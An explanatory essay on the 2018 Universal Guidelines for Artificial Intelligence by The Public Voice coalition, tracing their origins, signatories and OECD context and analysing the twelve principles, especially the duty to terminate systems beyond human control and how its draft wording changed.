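# The Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence and the duty to terminate systems beyond human control

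## Who wrote the Universal Guidelines, and for whom?

The Public Voice coalition, an international network of civil-society groups, published the *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* in Brussels on 23 October 2018. The guidelines set out twelve principles for the design and use of AI systems. Two give rights to individuals, eight place obligations on the institutions responsible for the systems, and two prohibit certain practices. The twelfth, the "Termination Obligation", requires an institution that has established an AI system to terminate it if human control of the system is no longer possible.

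The guidelines have no legal force of their own. The coalition proposed them and asked in the preamble that others build them into ethical standards, national law, international agreements and the systems themselves. Any effect the termination duty has therefore depends on who adopted it, and most of those who pressed governments to adopt it had written it themselves.

### From encryption to algorithms

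The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy organisation that has worked on privacy and civil liberties in Washington since 1994, created The Public Voice coalition. EPIC's president in 2018 was Marc Rotenberg, a specialist in privacy law. According to its mission page, the coalition was founded in 1996 to promote public participation in decisions about the future of the Internet. The Ford Foundation and the Open Society Institute provided its first funding, and EPIC now supports it through a fund of its own.

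The coalition's first cause was encryption, which governments were then debating at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body based in Paris that sets policy standards for its member countries. Two decades later, in *The Future of Innovation and Digital Transformation*, Rotenberg (2018) told an OECD meeting that justice ministries and intelligence agencies had wanted to limit encryption because they feared it would make crime harder to detect. The coalition brought cryptographers and legal scholars to argue against limits, and the OECD later adopted cryptography guidelines that took account of both police concerns and innovation. Rotenberg presented this as a success, though the order of events alone doesn't show how much the coalition influenced the outcome. The coalition did settle on holding events as a way of working. The Public Voice's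 *International Civil Society Coalition To Discuss Global Privacy Standards* records an encryption conference in September 1996 and another event in Ottawa in October 1998, timed to coincide with a meeting of OECD ministers.

EPIC's work on AI began with automated decisions about people. *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the National Science Foundation* (2018) traces it to a campaign for "algorithmic transparency" that EPIC began in 2014. Its examples are risk scores for criminal defendants, facial recognition that misidentifies people who aren't white, and gender-biased hiring software. All of these use personal data to sort people, so a privacy organisation had an obvious interest in them. In 2018, after a White House meeting on AI that was closed to the public, EPIC joined scientific societies and nearly a hundred experts in a petition for public comment on US AI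 policy. The National Science Foundation asked for comments that September. In October, EPIC urged the agency to adopt the Universal Guidelines, which had been released three days earlier.

The structure of the guidelines also came from privacy law. The Public Voice's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Explanatory Memorandum and References* (2018) explains that the coalition took the pairing of "institutions" with obligations and "individuals" with rights from fair information practices, the basic rules of data protection. Under those rules, whoever collects personal data owes duties to the people the data describe. The coalition applied the same structure to AI systems. It used "institutions" for the public and private bodies that develop and deploy such systems, and preferred that word to "organization" to stress that the obligations are permanent.

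The memorandum ends with twenty references. Some are laws and official instruments on privacy: the US Privacy Act of 1974, the OECD's Privacy Guidelines of 1980, the Council of Europe's Convention 108 and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Others are recent statements on the ethics of computing, including the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 and *Ethically Aligned Design* by the engineering society IEEE. A few are books, the oldest being Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The coalition connects only the transparency principle to particular laws, and it names no source for the termination duty.

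In its notice *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), CSISAC, the council that represents civil society in the OECD's digital work, calls the Madrid Privacy Declaration of 2009 the "main reference document" for the undertaking. In The Public Voice's *The Madrid Privacy Declaration*, civil-society groups reaffirmed fair information practices, urged countries to adopt privacy laws, and called for a moratorium on new systems of mass surveillance until independent authorities had evaluated them. The groups timed it for the annual meeting of the world's data protection commissioners, the officials who enforce privacy law. They produced it much as the coalition later produced the Universal Guidelines. Twelve days before the release, Rodriguez (2009), in *Call for Signatures*, told a mailing list that the organisers of a conference held alongside the commissioners' meeting had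 prepared the text and were collecting signatures.

### Two weeks in October

The coalition issued the Universal Guidelines under its own name, without individual authors. Two contributors are known from speaker biographies in the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP)'s *Universal Guidelines for AI*, written for a later anniversary conference. Rotenberg "helped draft" the text, and Lorraine Kisselburgh, a Purdue University scholar of technology and society who was in residence at EPIC in 2018, helped develop it. Rotenberg founded CAIDP, which has promoted the guidelines in recent years, and Kisselburgh has chaired it. The Michael Dukakis Institute's notice *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence of EPIC* (2018) credits only Rotenberg, who sat on one of the institute's committees.

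The earliest dated version is The Public Voice's draft *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), marked 9 October. It already gives the date and place of the release, along with an address for comments and a blank space for signatories. It contains all twelve headings in some form, including the termination duty, although the coalition later reworded several principles, the twelfth among them. On 17 October CSISAC invited its members and others to sign. The final wording of the opening paragraph was online by the morning of 22 October, when a mailing-list post, *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), reproduced it.

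The coalition had less than two weeks between the marked draft and the finished text. Rotenberg told the OECD in November that the recommendations followed "extensive consultation" with experts, human rights advocates and civil-society leaders. That may well be true of the months before 9 October, but it can't be confirmed from the dated drafts. People were signing while the text was still changing, or very soon afterwards, so some of the first signatories may have endorsed a twelfth principle that read differently from the published one.

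The coalition released the guidelines at "AI, Ethics, and Fundamental Rights", a symposium it held in Brussels. Homo Digitalis (2018), a Greek digital rights group that had signed, described the symposium as part of the 40th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners, which ran from 23 to 25 October. EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018) reported that Giovanni Buttarelli had endorsed the guidelines at the symposium. Buttarelli was then European Data Protection Supervisor, head of the independent authority that oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. His was the most senior official endorsement that EPIC announced, but it did not commit the EU or the conference's commissioners. The commissioners issued their own declaration on AI, which Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, list separately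 from the Universal Guidelines in a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics.

The field was crowded. Of the 84 documents in the same survey, 88 per cent had appeared after 2016, and companies and government agencies had written the largest shares. EPIC's description of the Universal Guidelines as "the first human rights framework for AI" is hard to accept as it stands, because the coalition's own reference list includes the Toronto Declaration. In that document, Amnesty International and Access Now had applied the rights to equality and non-discrimination to machine learning earlier in 2018. EPIC could more plausibly have claimed that the Universal Guidelines were broad, since they range from transparency and data quality to cybersecurity and termination.

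### The signatures

EPIC kept a running count of endorsements and cited it often. In EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence to be Released in Brussels*, which went out before the symposium, the figures were already more than 150 experts and 40 organisations, from more than 30 countries. Two days after the release EPIC (2018) put them at over 200 individuals and 50 organisations and, with support growing, invited experts from every discipline to add their names. In December EPIC (2018) told a committee of the US Congress that more than 230 experts and 60 organisations had signed. On 11 March 2019 EPIC (2019) counted more than 250 experts and 60 associations in more than 40 countries. (EPIC's filing of October 2018 also has a figure of "over 250", but that one adds organisations and experts together.)

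The signatories include prominent organisations such as the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the Federation of American Scientists, the European consumer organisation BEUC and Privacy International. The individuals include the security technologist Bruce Schneier, the computer scientists Terry Winograd and Ben Shneiderman, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Shoshana Zuboff of Harvard, all prominent in their own right. Garry Kasparov, Cathy O'Neil and Frank Pasquale, whose books are listed in the memorandum's references, also signed.

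Other entries are stranger. Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023) reprints the 2018 list, with 76 entries for organisations. They include the staffing company Adecco and software firms such as Ivalua and Valohai. One organisation is listed as "Nn3rBi4GwJMRk", of Fiji, and another as "tsokebwank", of Nepal. Mexico's education ministry also appears, perhaps only because someone who worked there filled in the form. Several individuals, including John Podesta, appear twice. The Spanish firm Kanteron Systems is on the "2018" list, but Kanteron Systems' *Kanteron endorses the Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) dates from January 2020. Evidently anyone could sign, the form stayed open for a long time, and nobody checked the entries carefully.

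The prominent signatories show that the guidelines had serious support among privacy scholars, consumer groups and some computer scientists. The signature totals are weaker evidence because everyone who signed endorsed twelve principles at once. We can't infer from them how many signatories had thought about the termination duty or would have defended it alone. None of the large AI developers signed as an organisation, although the obligations fall on institutions like them.

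CAIDP reopened the declaration for signature in 2023, on its fifth anniversary, and over a hundred more people had signed by mid-November. They included Wonki Min, a former South Korean vice minister who had chaired the OECD's expert group on AI.

### A seat at the OECD

The guidelines had several intended readers. According to the memorandum, the word "guidelines" follows the practice of policy frameworks directed mainly at governments and private companies, and the coalition was concerned with AI systems that affect people's rights. Its first concern was decisions about jobs, housing, credit and criminal sentences. The coalition also had the OECD in mind. Six days before the release, CSISAC announced that it planned to make the guidelines the main reference for its own work on AI and to propose them as a reference for OECD policy.

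The OECD dates from 1961, and its members are countries with market economies and democratic institutions. Most of its work happens in committees, where national delegates and OECD analysts discuss proposals until they reach a consensus. Business and trade unions have taken part through their own advisory bodies since 1962. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), civil-society groups fought for more than a decade for equal treatment. They succeeded in 2008, when the OECD recognised the Civil Society Information Society Advisory Council (CSISAC) after a ministerial meeting in Seoul.

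CSISAC represents civil society in the OECD's committee on digital economy policy. It passes information between civil society and the committee, puts forward experts and joins in the committee's discussions, but this role does not give civil society a veto over what governments adopt. Its members must endorse a civil-society declaration made in Seoul, and they may not represent a business, a technical organisation or a government body. CSISAC also helps people attend meetings. In *OECD draft Council Recommendation of AI is now final* (2019), World Privacy Forum, a US privacy group, thanks CSISAC and the Public Voice for arranging its attendance when the committee took up AI.

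CSISAC did not come to support the guidelines independently. It credits the Public Voice coalition with winning its recognition, and its donors include EPIC's Public Voice project. EPIC (2020) says that it helped to establish the council. According to CSISAC's own news page, Rotenberg was already representing it in an OECD steering group in 2017, while he led EPIC. He spoke at the OECD in November 2018 under both affiliations. The recommendations of the Universal Guidelines by EPIC, the Public Voice, CSISAC and later CAIDP are therefore closer to one endorsement than to four.

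### What each kind of text can require

The memorandum's references include all four kinds of text that matter for the termination duty. The Madrid Declaration, like the Universal Guidelines, is a civil-society statement. Such a statement is not legally binding, even on the people who sign it, but it can help persuade officials or give them wording to copy.

The OECD's 1980 Privacy Guidelines and its 2019 Recommendation on AI, which contains the OECD AI Principles, are non-binding intergovernmental texts. Governments agreed on their wording, which gives them political weight that a petition lacks. CSISAC argues that consensus turns OECD recommendations into "de facto standards" even though they have no legal force. When it announced its AI Principles, the OECD similarly conceded that they are not legally binding and pointed to the influence of earlier OECD principles, in a press release that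 the German research centre DFKI reposted as *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence*. A government that disregards a recommendation may have to explain itself to other members, but no court will order it to comply.

Convention 108 is a treaty and binds the states that ratify it, so the Madrid signatories urged countries that had not yet ratified it to do so. Even after ratification, the obligation usually rests on the state, which has to change its own law or practice before companies are affected.

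A statute applies directly to institutions, as the US Privacy Act does to federal agencies. The GDPR, an EU regulation, applies to companies and public bodies across the Union without any further national law, and regulators can fine those who break it. Only a law of this kind could require an operator to shut down an AI system or face a penalty.

A document's legal force is a poor guide to how demanding its wording is. The Universal Guidelines phrase nearly every obligation as a "must" but are not legally binding, while a statute backed by heavy fines may require only reasonable precautions.

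## What do the twelve principles require?

Most of the twelve principles are only a sentence or two long. An institution that wanted to comply would also need the explanatory memorandum, which Rotenberg (2018) described to the US National Science Foundation as "interpretive guidance". The memorandum narrows the range of systems that the principles cover. It also makes explicit the principles' implied duty not to go ahead with dangerous systems.

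### Which systems, and whose responsibility

The principles refer to "AI systems" without limit, but in the memorandum The Public Voice restricts them to systems that affect people's rights. The coalition declined to define "artificial intelligence", which it called a broad and imprecise term. It assumed only that AI involves some automated decision-making, and it counted rule-based programs as AI along with machine learning. A bank whose software adds up points for income and years of employment therefore has the same duties as a bank that uses a neural network.

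This breadth means an institution can't avoid the guidelines by arguing that its software isn't really AI. But it also means that only the phrase about people's rights limits the scope, and the coalition did not list the rights it had in mind. A refused loan clearly falls within the scope, because the preamble lists credit as a concern. A warehouse robot is a harder case, because it may affect nobody's rights until it injures someone, yet one of the principles deals specifically with systems that control physical devices.

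The preamble places "primary responsibility" on the institutions that fund, develop and deploy AI systems, but the memorandum's definition of institutions leaves out funders. A research agency that pays for a system therefore shares the responsibility in the preamble, though it is hard to find a numbered principle that sets out its duties. EPIC (2018) evidently saw a role for funders, since it asked the National Science Foundation to promote and enforce the guidelines across the funding, research and deployment of American AI systems.

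### Two rights

The right to transparency entitles people to know the basis of any AI decision that concerns them, including the factors, logic and techniques behind it. The coalition was mainly concerned with decisions that go against the person. It accepted that someone might be unable to interpret the basis of a particular decision but insisted that an explanation must be possible. An institution that cannot explain its system therefore fails this principle, even if it is willing to disclose what it has.

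The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) later faced the same problem in a ruling on the screening of airline passengers' records, as Rotenberg (2022) describes in *The Law of Artificial Intelligence and the Protection of Fundamental Rights*. The court observed that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had produced a match. A passenger would then have no effective way to challenge the result in court.

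The right to human determination unconditionally entitles everyone to a final decision made by a person, but the memorandum describes a much weaker requirement. There, the coalition conceded that nobody could practically insert a human decision before each action of an autonomous vehicle. It wrote that, where an automated system fails, the principle should be understood to require a human assessment of the outcome. This gives people only a review after something has gone wrong. The coalition did not make clear whether the weaker version also applies to decisions that a person could easily make in time, such as whether to grant a loan.

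### Seven obligations

The termination duty is the eighth obligation on institutions. The other seven concern how an institution builds and runs its system.

The identification obligation requires that the public know which institution is responsible for a system. The coalition's reason was that a system may hold a great deal of information about a person who doesn't know who operates it. In the memorandum, the coalition also wanted the AI system itself to be identified, which the principle does not mention.

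The fairness obligation requires institutions to ensure that their systems do not reflect "unfair bias" or make "impermissible discriminatory decisions". The coalition held that all automated systems make biased decisions, so it asked only that the bias not be "normatively unfair". It admitted that there is no simple test for this, but ruled out judging a system by its objective outcomes alone. It also wanted institutions to consider existing unfairness that a system might make worse.

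The assessment and accountability obligation allows deployment only after an "adequate evaluation" of a system's purpose, objectives, benefits and risks. It also makes institutions responsible for the decisions their systems make. The memorandum extends the assessment into deployment, so a single report before launch isn't enough.

Institutions must also ensure that decisions are accurate, reliable and valid. The coalition wanted these terms read both separately and together, which makes sense because a system can meet one and fail another. A credit score that comes out the same every time is reliable, but it isn't valid if it measures something other than the likelihood of repayment. The data quality obligation, which follows from this one, requires institutions to establish where their data came from and ensure that the data are good enough and relevant.

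The public safety obligation requires institutions to assess the risks of systems that direct or control physical devices, and to put safety controls in place. The cybersecurity obligation requires them to secure their systems against attack. The coalition derived it from the public safety obligation because hostile actors may target even a well-designed system.

*Next Steps on the U.S. AI Bill of Rights* (Kisselburgh and Rotenberg, 2021) lists fairness and accountability among the rights of individuals, although in the 2018 text both are obligations of institutions. The difference could matter to someone refused a loan, because a right belongs to a person who can claim it, whereas the 2018 text does not specify who may insist that an institution meet its obligations.

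### Two prohibitions

No public or private institution may establish or maintain a secret profiling system. The coalition treated this ban as a consequence of the identification obligation, because people cannot hold anyone to account for a profile they don't know about.

The ban on "unitary scoring" applies only to national governments, which may not keep a single score on a citizen or resident for many purposes. Data protection law already disfavours universal identifiers, such as one number that links all of a person's records. The coalition considered a universal score worse because it also predetermines how the person will fare in several areas of life. Kisselburgh and Rotenberg cited China's social scoring, in which they said a score can determine a person's housing, job and transport.

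The coalition saw some risk that companies would also produce unitary scores. It left those to competition and regulation, and argued that nothing comparable could restrain a government. It is less certain which levels of government the term "national government" covers. The German translation published by The Public Voice (2018) uses "Kein Staat" ("no state"), which could more easily include a regional authority than the English does.

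### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's software rejects a woman's loan application because of a score the bank bought from a credit agency. A similar dispute led to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA and the GDPR.

Under the guidelines, she could ask for the factors and the logic behind the refusal. The applicant in the German case, known as OQ, asked for much the same. According to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, SCHUFA gave OQ the score and a broad outline of its methods, but withheld the individual elements and their weights as trade secrets. The guidelines contain no exception for trade secrets. They do not mention weights either, though it is hard to see how anyone could explain the logic of a score without them.

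She could also demand that a person make the final decision, but this might gain her very little. In the German case, a bank employee made the refusal, as the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* points out, which would seem to satisfy the guidelines as written. But the court thought the SCHUFA score settled the matter "in almost all cases", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. It therefore held that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. The guidelines have no equivalent test, and do not require the person who decides to have the time, information or authority to disagree with the software.

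In other respects the guidelines give people more protection than the law does. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts fully automated decisions only if they have legal or similarly significant effects, and it permits even those if the person expressly consents, a contract makes them necessary, or a specific law allows them. The guidelines have neither the threshold nor the exceptions. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes an Austrian customer with a good credit score who was refused a mobile phone contract worth EUR 10 a month after an automated credit check. Under the guidelines she would have the same two rights as someone refused a mortgage. The ban on unitary scoring would not help her, even though the credit assessment was used outside lending, because a private company made it.

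Before using its software, the bank must evaluate it, check it for unfair bias, secure it, and make sure that its decisions are accurate and its data relevant. If the bank buys a score from an agency that won't reveal what goes into it, the bank cannot know whether the data are relevant, and it should either obtain that information or stop relying on the score. The public safety obligation doesn't apply because the software controls no physical device.

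The guidelines do not divide the duties between the bank and the agency, so each might point to the other as "the institution responsible". European law addresses this for credit scoring by requiring the agency as well as the lender to comply with Article 22, according to Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision Making under the GDPR*. The guidelines also do not give the applicant a remedy, such as compensation or an authority to complain to.

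### The duty not to start

The assessment obligation requires an evaluation before deployment but doesn't specify what should happen if the result is bad. In the memorandum, the coalition wrote that a central purpose of the assessment is to decide whether the system should exist. If the assessment reveals "substantial risks", such as those to public safety or cybersecurity, "the project should not move forward".

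This counterpart of the termination duty applies before a system is in use and depends on risk, while the termination duty applies to an established system and depends on a loss of human control. The earlier duty is easier to obey because nobody relies on the system yet and nobody has to switch it off. An institution that expects to lose control of a system would presumably have found a substantial risk, so it should never reach the point of having to terminate the system.

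Read literally, though, the duty not to start is too strict. Autonomous vehicles pose a substantial risk to public safety, but the coalition wrote about them as systems that would operate. The public safety obligation requires institutions to implement safety controls, which would be pointless if any substantial risk ended the project. The sensible reading is that the project should stop if substantial risks remain after the institution has done what it can to reduce them. Even then, it isn't clear whether large benefits could justify going ahead, because the principle requires institutions to evaluate benefits as well as risks, while the memorandum makes the decision depend on risks alone.

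The two duties also leave a gap. Suppose an institution finds, a year after launch, that its system is dangerous but still fully under its control. The termination duty doesn't apply, because control remains possible. Whether the institution has to shut the system down anyway is open to dispute. The memorandum calls for assessment during deployment, and one could argue that a running project should not "move forward" either. But the coalition wrote the "move forward" sentence about whether to establish a system, and it used "should" where the numbered obligations mostly use "must". In either case, the institution does the assessment itself, and it may already have spent a great deal of money on the project.

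### What changed after 9 October

The assessment requirement was a late addition. In the draft of 9 October, The Public Voice had only an "Accountability Obligation", which made institutions responsible for their systems' decisions. A form of the termination duty was already there, so the duty to stop entered the text before the duty not to start. The two rights and the cybersecurity obligation stayed as they were. The coalition made these other changes of substance to the preamble and the first eleven principles:

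| Subject | Draft of 9 October | Final text | Effect on the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary responsibility | Those who develop and deploy | Those who fund, develop and deploy | Wider |
| Identification | "True operator" | "Institution responsible" | Uncertain |
| Fairness | No "bias" | No "unfair bias" | Narrower |
| Assessment | No requirement | Adequate evaluation before deployment | Wider |
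| Accuracy | Includes replicability | Omits replicability | Narrower |
| Data quality | Later uses must fit the original purpose | No limit on later uses | Narrower |
| Public safety | Assess risks | Assess risks and implement safety controls | Wider |
| Secret profiling | No "secret profile on an individual" | No "secret profiling system" | Mixed |
| Government scoring | No "score" | No "general-purpose score" | Narrower |

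Some of the narrower wording was probably unavoidable. If all automated systems reflect bias, as the coalition believed, no institution could have met the draft's fairness obligation. The draft's ban on any government "score" would have covered exam results and estimates of tax fraud. The removal of the limit on secondary use is more surprising in a document that came out of the privacy movement. Under the draft, a bank that collected people's financial records to assess loans by AI could not have reused them to sell insurance. The final text requires only that input data be relevant, which does not restrict how they are used later. Dropping replicability was also a loss, because reproducing a decision is a good way for an outside examiner to check it.

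The change to the profiling ban narrows it in one way and widens it in another. A single secret file might no longer break the rule, but an institution now breaks it by setting up a secret profiling system, even before it has profiled anyone.

Together, the changes loosened the rules on data and scoring and tightened those on safety. The coalition did not explain the changes in the memorandum. The notice from the Michael Dukakis Institute reproduced the draft's principles, so anyone who signed relying on it had endorsed a limit on secondary use that the published guidelines do not contain.

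### Which principles would work as rules

An inspector could enforce parts of the guidelines almost as written. They could easily check whether an institution has published its name, recorded where its data came from, carried out an evaluation before deployment, or let a person make the final decision. The ban on secret profiling is also fairly clear, though a legislature would have to decide whether to exempt police investigations.

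Other principles need a standard that the coalition did not supply. An inspector can check that an evaluation exists, but not whether it is "adequate", because the guidelines set no method and name no one to review it. The accuracy obligation is too strict, because it requires institutions to "ensure" accurate decisions and no lender can predict repayment without mistakes. A regulator would have to set a tolerable error rate and decide which errors matter more, since a lender that refuses fewer reliable borrowers will usually accept more who default.

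The term "impermissible" discrimination is easier to apply than "unfair" bias because a court can use existing law to interpret it. The *Toronto Declaration* quotes a human-rights definition that covers differences in treatment with the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights. Under that definition, a lender could discriminate without intending to. The coalition did not adopt the definition, which in any case would not settle what the word "unfair" adds.

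In 2021 Kisselburgh and Rotenberg advised the White House to aim for a few clear principles and to avoid unnecessary qualifiers, loopholes and exceptions. That advice suits a manifesto and helps explain why the guidelines are so short, but qualifiers such as "unfair" and "general-purpose" entered the text for good reasons, and a statute would need more of them. Rotenberg wrote in 2022 that the European Law Institute's principles on automated decisions, published that year, had "more focus and practical application". They require, for example, that an institution be able to trace how it reached a particular decision, which would give a refused borrower a more definite explanation than a general description of the software.

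The coalition's successors have not revised the guidelines to fill these gaps. When the Center for AI and Digital Policy reprinted the memorandum in 2023, it named sustainability and gender equity as issues that had emerged since 2018, but it left the explanations of the twelve principles unchanged and added only the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to the references.

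## What does the duty to terminate say, and was it new?

The Public Voice stated the termination duty in one sentence. Whoever "has established" an AI system must "terminate" it once human control is "no longer possible", and the coalition called this "an affirmative obligation". Each of these phrases has more than one reasonable meaning, and the meanings chosen determine who would have to shut down which systems.

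### Who has to act

"Established" is an odd verb here, because the coalition wrote in the preamble of institutions that "fund, develop, and deploy" AI systems. "Established" could mean either building a system or putting it to use.

Suppose an insurer handles claims with software built on a language model it rents from a developer, and its staff can no longer correct what the software does. The insurer established the claims system, so the insurer must terminate it. But the developer established the model, which may be working normally for thousands of other customers. If "the system" means the model, the developer could have to withdraw it from everyone because of one insurer's trouble. It makes more sense to treat the claims software as the system and the insurer as the institution responsible. The developer would then have no duty under the twelfth principle, even if a fault in its model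 caused the problem.

The duty is harder to apply to openly released models. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who downloads them can run a copy. If a university loses control of its copy, it must terminate that copy, because it has established a system in the ordinary sense. But if all the copies together count as one system, the developer would have to terminate copies that it can't reach. Treating each copy as a separate system avoids that result but leaves the developer without a duty once others have the weights.

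The verb also leaves out institutions that inherit a system. The ban on secret profiling applies to institutions that "establish or maintain" a profiling system, while the termination duty mentions only establishing. A hospital that acquired its scheduling software in a merger could argue that it only maintains the software. The coalition probably did not intend this, since it meant the obligations to be permanent.

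### An affirmative obligation

An affirmative obligation is a duty to act rather than to refrain from acting. If a city loses control of a program that decides benefit claims, it has to shut the program down without waiting for a complaint or a regulator's order. Telling staff to ignore the results while the program keeps running would not comply.

It is less clear whether the city must also monitor the program for a loss of control. On a narrow reading, the duty begins when the city learns of the loss, so a city that never checks might never have a duty to terminate the program. A broader reading would require monitoring. The memorandum supports the broader reading because it extends the separate assessment obligation into deployment.

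The principle has no exceptions for cost, the system's benefits or its users' interests. In the memorandum, however, The Public Voice used milder language, writing that such a system "should be terminated" without repeating who should do it.

### Paused or deleted

To "terminate" a system could mean to stop running it, to retire it for good or to delete it. Suppose a delivery company's routing software no longer responds to corrections, so the company halts it, keeps the files, repairs the fault and restarts it a month later. The company would have complied if terminating means stopping, but not if it means retiring.

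In comments to the National Science Foundation, EPIC wrote that a system that performs badly in a new setting may need recalibration, or that there may be an argument for terminating it. EPIC presented termination there as an alternative to repair, which suggests something final. Elsewhere in the filing, EPIC called for terminating "the algorithm or system in use", which an institution could do by no longer using it. EPIC did not mention deletion in either passage.

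There is also a good reason not to require deletion, since wiping a system after losing control of it would destroy the evidence of what went wrong. In its February resolution on robotics, the European Parliament (2017) wanted investigators to have access to source code, input data and construction details after an accident.

The most workable reading is that the institution must take the system out of operation and keep it out unless control can be restored. Even this reading fits the wording imperfectly, because if a repair can restore control, someone could argue that control was possible all along and the duty never applied.

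### When control is no longer possible

The sentence is least clear about when the duty applies, because the coalition did not define control. A trading firm might be able to disconnect its software from the stock exchange but no longer be able to correct the software's strategy. If being able to stop a system counts as control, the firm still has control and may keep trading. But if control means being able to direct and correct the system, the firm must terminate the software, which it can still do.

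The reading based on direction and correction is better because the duty then applies while the firm can still shut the software down. On the other reading, the duty would begin only once the firm could no longer stop the software, which raises the separate question of whether anyone could obey it.

But people can control a system without approving its every action. For *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, Conn (2017) interviewed researchers about the human-control principle, one of the 23 Asilomar AI Principles that the Future of Life Institute published in 2017. The psychologist Joshua Greene gave the example of a walking robot. Nobody decides where it puts each foot, but a person has accepted that the robot will make those decisions as long as they don't conflict with a higher-level command. For the termination duty, this would mean that people lose control of a system when it makes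 decisions that nobody chose to leave to it and that nobody can stop it from making.

Greene saw a difficulty with his own account. A person who asks an assistant to solve a problem doesn't usually say not to break the law or spend all the company's money, because they both take those limits for granted. An institution that gives a flexible AI system an open-ended task also leaves most of the limits unstated, and may find it hard to show afterwards which decisions it had delegated.

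Under a stricter standard, which requires that a person be able to judge each decision in time, much existing software would count as beyond human control. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI researcher, told Conn that people had already surrendered control of stock trading and power plants in many ways, because they are too slow to respond to very fast events and can't keep thousands of variables in mind. By this standard, the termination duty would have required much of the financial industry to switch off its software in 2018. The coalition surely did not intend that, since the memorandum accepts autonomous vehicles that act before any person could intervene.

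Read literally, the word "possible" also narrows the duty. John Havens, who directed an IEEE initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, pointed Conn to research showing that people stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails and then struggle to respond when it does. A driver who has stopped watching the road could still take the wheel in principle, so control is still possible and the manufacturer has no duty to terminate the system, even though nobody is in control in practice.

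EPIC, which founded the coalition, recognised part of the problem. It told the National Science Foundation that researchers still needed to work out how much autonomy suits each application and to develop "assessment tools to determine loss of autonomy", by which it presumably meant the loss of human control. The duty to terminate depends on that loss, so EPIC was asking for research into how to detect when the duty applies.

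EPIC then applied the duty to cases that don't involve a loss of control. In its discussion of employment, it wrote that the obligation covers decision-making systems that an assessment has found to be "unfair, invalid, or discriminatory". Its main example of bias in hiring was Amazon's recruitment software, which disadvantaged women. Amazon could stop using that software whenever it liked and, according to the Reuters headline that EPIC cited, had scrapped it.

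Rotenberg and Kisselburgh, who both signed the filing, had worked on the guidelines, so their reading deserves some weight. It would also fill a gap in the guidelines by covering harmful systems that an institution still controls. But it is hard to reconcile with the sentence they were interpreting, because a company can control an unfair system, and the guidelines already have a separate fairness obligation.

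### The draft of 9 October

Two weeks before the release, The Public Voice used a different wording, which required an institution to terminate a system "if it will lose control of the system". The Michael Dukakis Institute's notice used the same words.

The draft required institutions to act before they lost control. A company that expected an update to make its system impossible to correct would have had to terminate the system while it still could. Under the final text, the company may wait until it has lost control. The draft was more cautious in this respect and easier to obey. Read literally, though, it applied only to an institution that "will lose" control, so unlike the final text it did not cover the worst case, in which an institution has already lost control without warning.

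The coalition also changed whose control counts. The draft required termination when the institution itself was about to lose control of a system, while under the final text human control of any kind seems to be enough to avoid it. If criminals were about to take over a hospital's software, the draft would have required the hospital to terminate it. Under the final text, the hospital could argue that the software is still under human control, since the criminals are human. The draft might also have required a developer to terminate a model before publishing its weights, because the developer would have been about to lose control of it. The final text doesn't, as long as the people who run the copies can control them.

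The new wording avoids at least one absurd result. A company that sells a system loses control of it, so the draft, read literally, would have required the company to terminate the system before handing it over. The new wording also no longer requires institutions to predict whether they will lose control of a system, but it removes their duty to act even when they have already predicted that they will.

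There is no known record of why the wording changed. The coalition did not mention the draft in the memorandum, and EPIC did not explain the new wording in its filing. The coalition may have thought that another late addition, the requirement to evaluate a system before deployment, already covered the risks an institution could foresee. That would explain the change only partly at best, because the coalition also wanted assessments after launch and attached no clear duty to terminate to them.

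### What the memorandum leaves out

In a three-sentence explanation, the coalition called the termination duty "the ultimate statement of accountability for an AI system". It said the duty presumes that systems must remain within human control, and repeated that a system should be terminated if this is no longer possible. In this explanation, termination is a matter of responsibility. An institution that can't control a system can't properly answer for what the system does, so it shouldn't run it.

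That is a reasonable justification, but an institution would need to know several other things before acting. The coalition did not say who decides that control has been lost. By default the institution would decide, and it would often have a commercial reason to conclude that it still had control. An outside inspector would be more independent but would know less about the system, and would need access that the guidelines do not provide.

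The coalition didn't set a deadline for termination either. Software that drives a vehicle might need to be shut down within seconds, while a program that assigns parking permits could probably run until the end of the week without much harm. The coalition also didn't say who should enforce the duty or propose a penalty for ignoring it. As a civil-society group, it couldn't have created a penalty, but it could have recommended one to the legislatures it hoped would adopt the guidelines.

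The most serious omission is that the duty does not address people who depend on the system. If software that adjusts hospital ventilators stops accepting instructions, switching it off at once might kill patients it is still keeping alive. The memorandum includes the principle that AI systems should "above all else" do no harm, which a hospital could rely on to delay the shutdown until it had moved the patients to other machines. But the coalition did not connect that principle to the termination duty.

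The European Parliament had already considered a similar problem in its 2017 resolution, which warned that switching off devices implanted in the body could endanger health and even life. It recommended independent bodies to keep servicing vital medical devices after the original supplier had stopped, and suggested requiring manufacturers to give those bodies their design instructions, including source code. The coalition could have added a comparable rule requiring an institution to arrange a replacement for any system on which people's lives depend.

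### Earlier texts

In the memorandum, the coalition claimed to have put forward "new principles not previously found in similar policy frameworks", but did not say which ones were new. The termination duty is an obvious candidate, although by 2018 several organisations had already written about human control, and some about off-switches.

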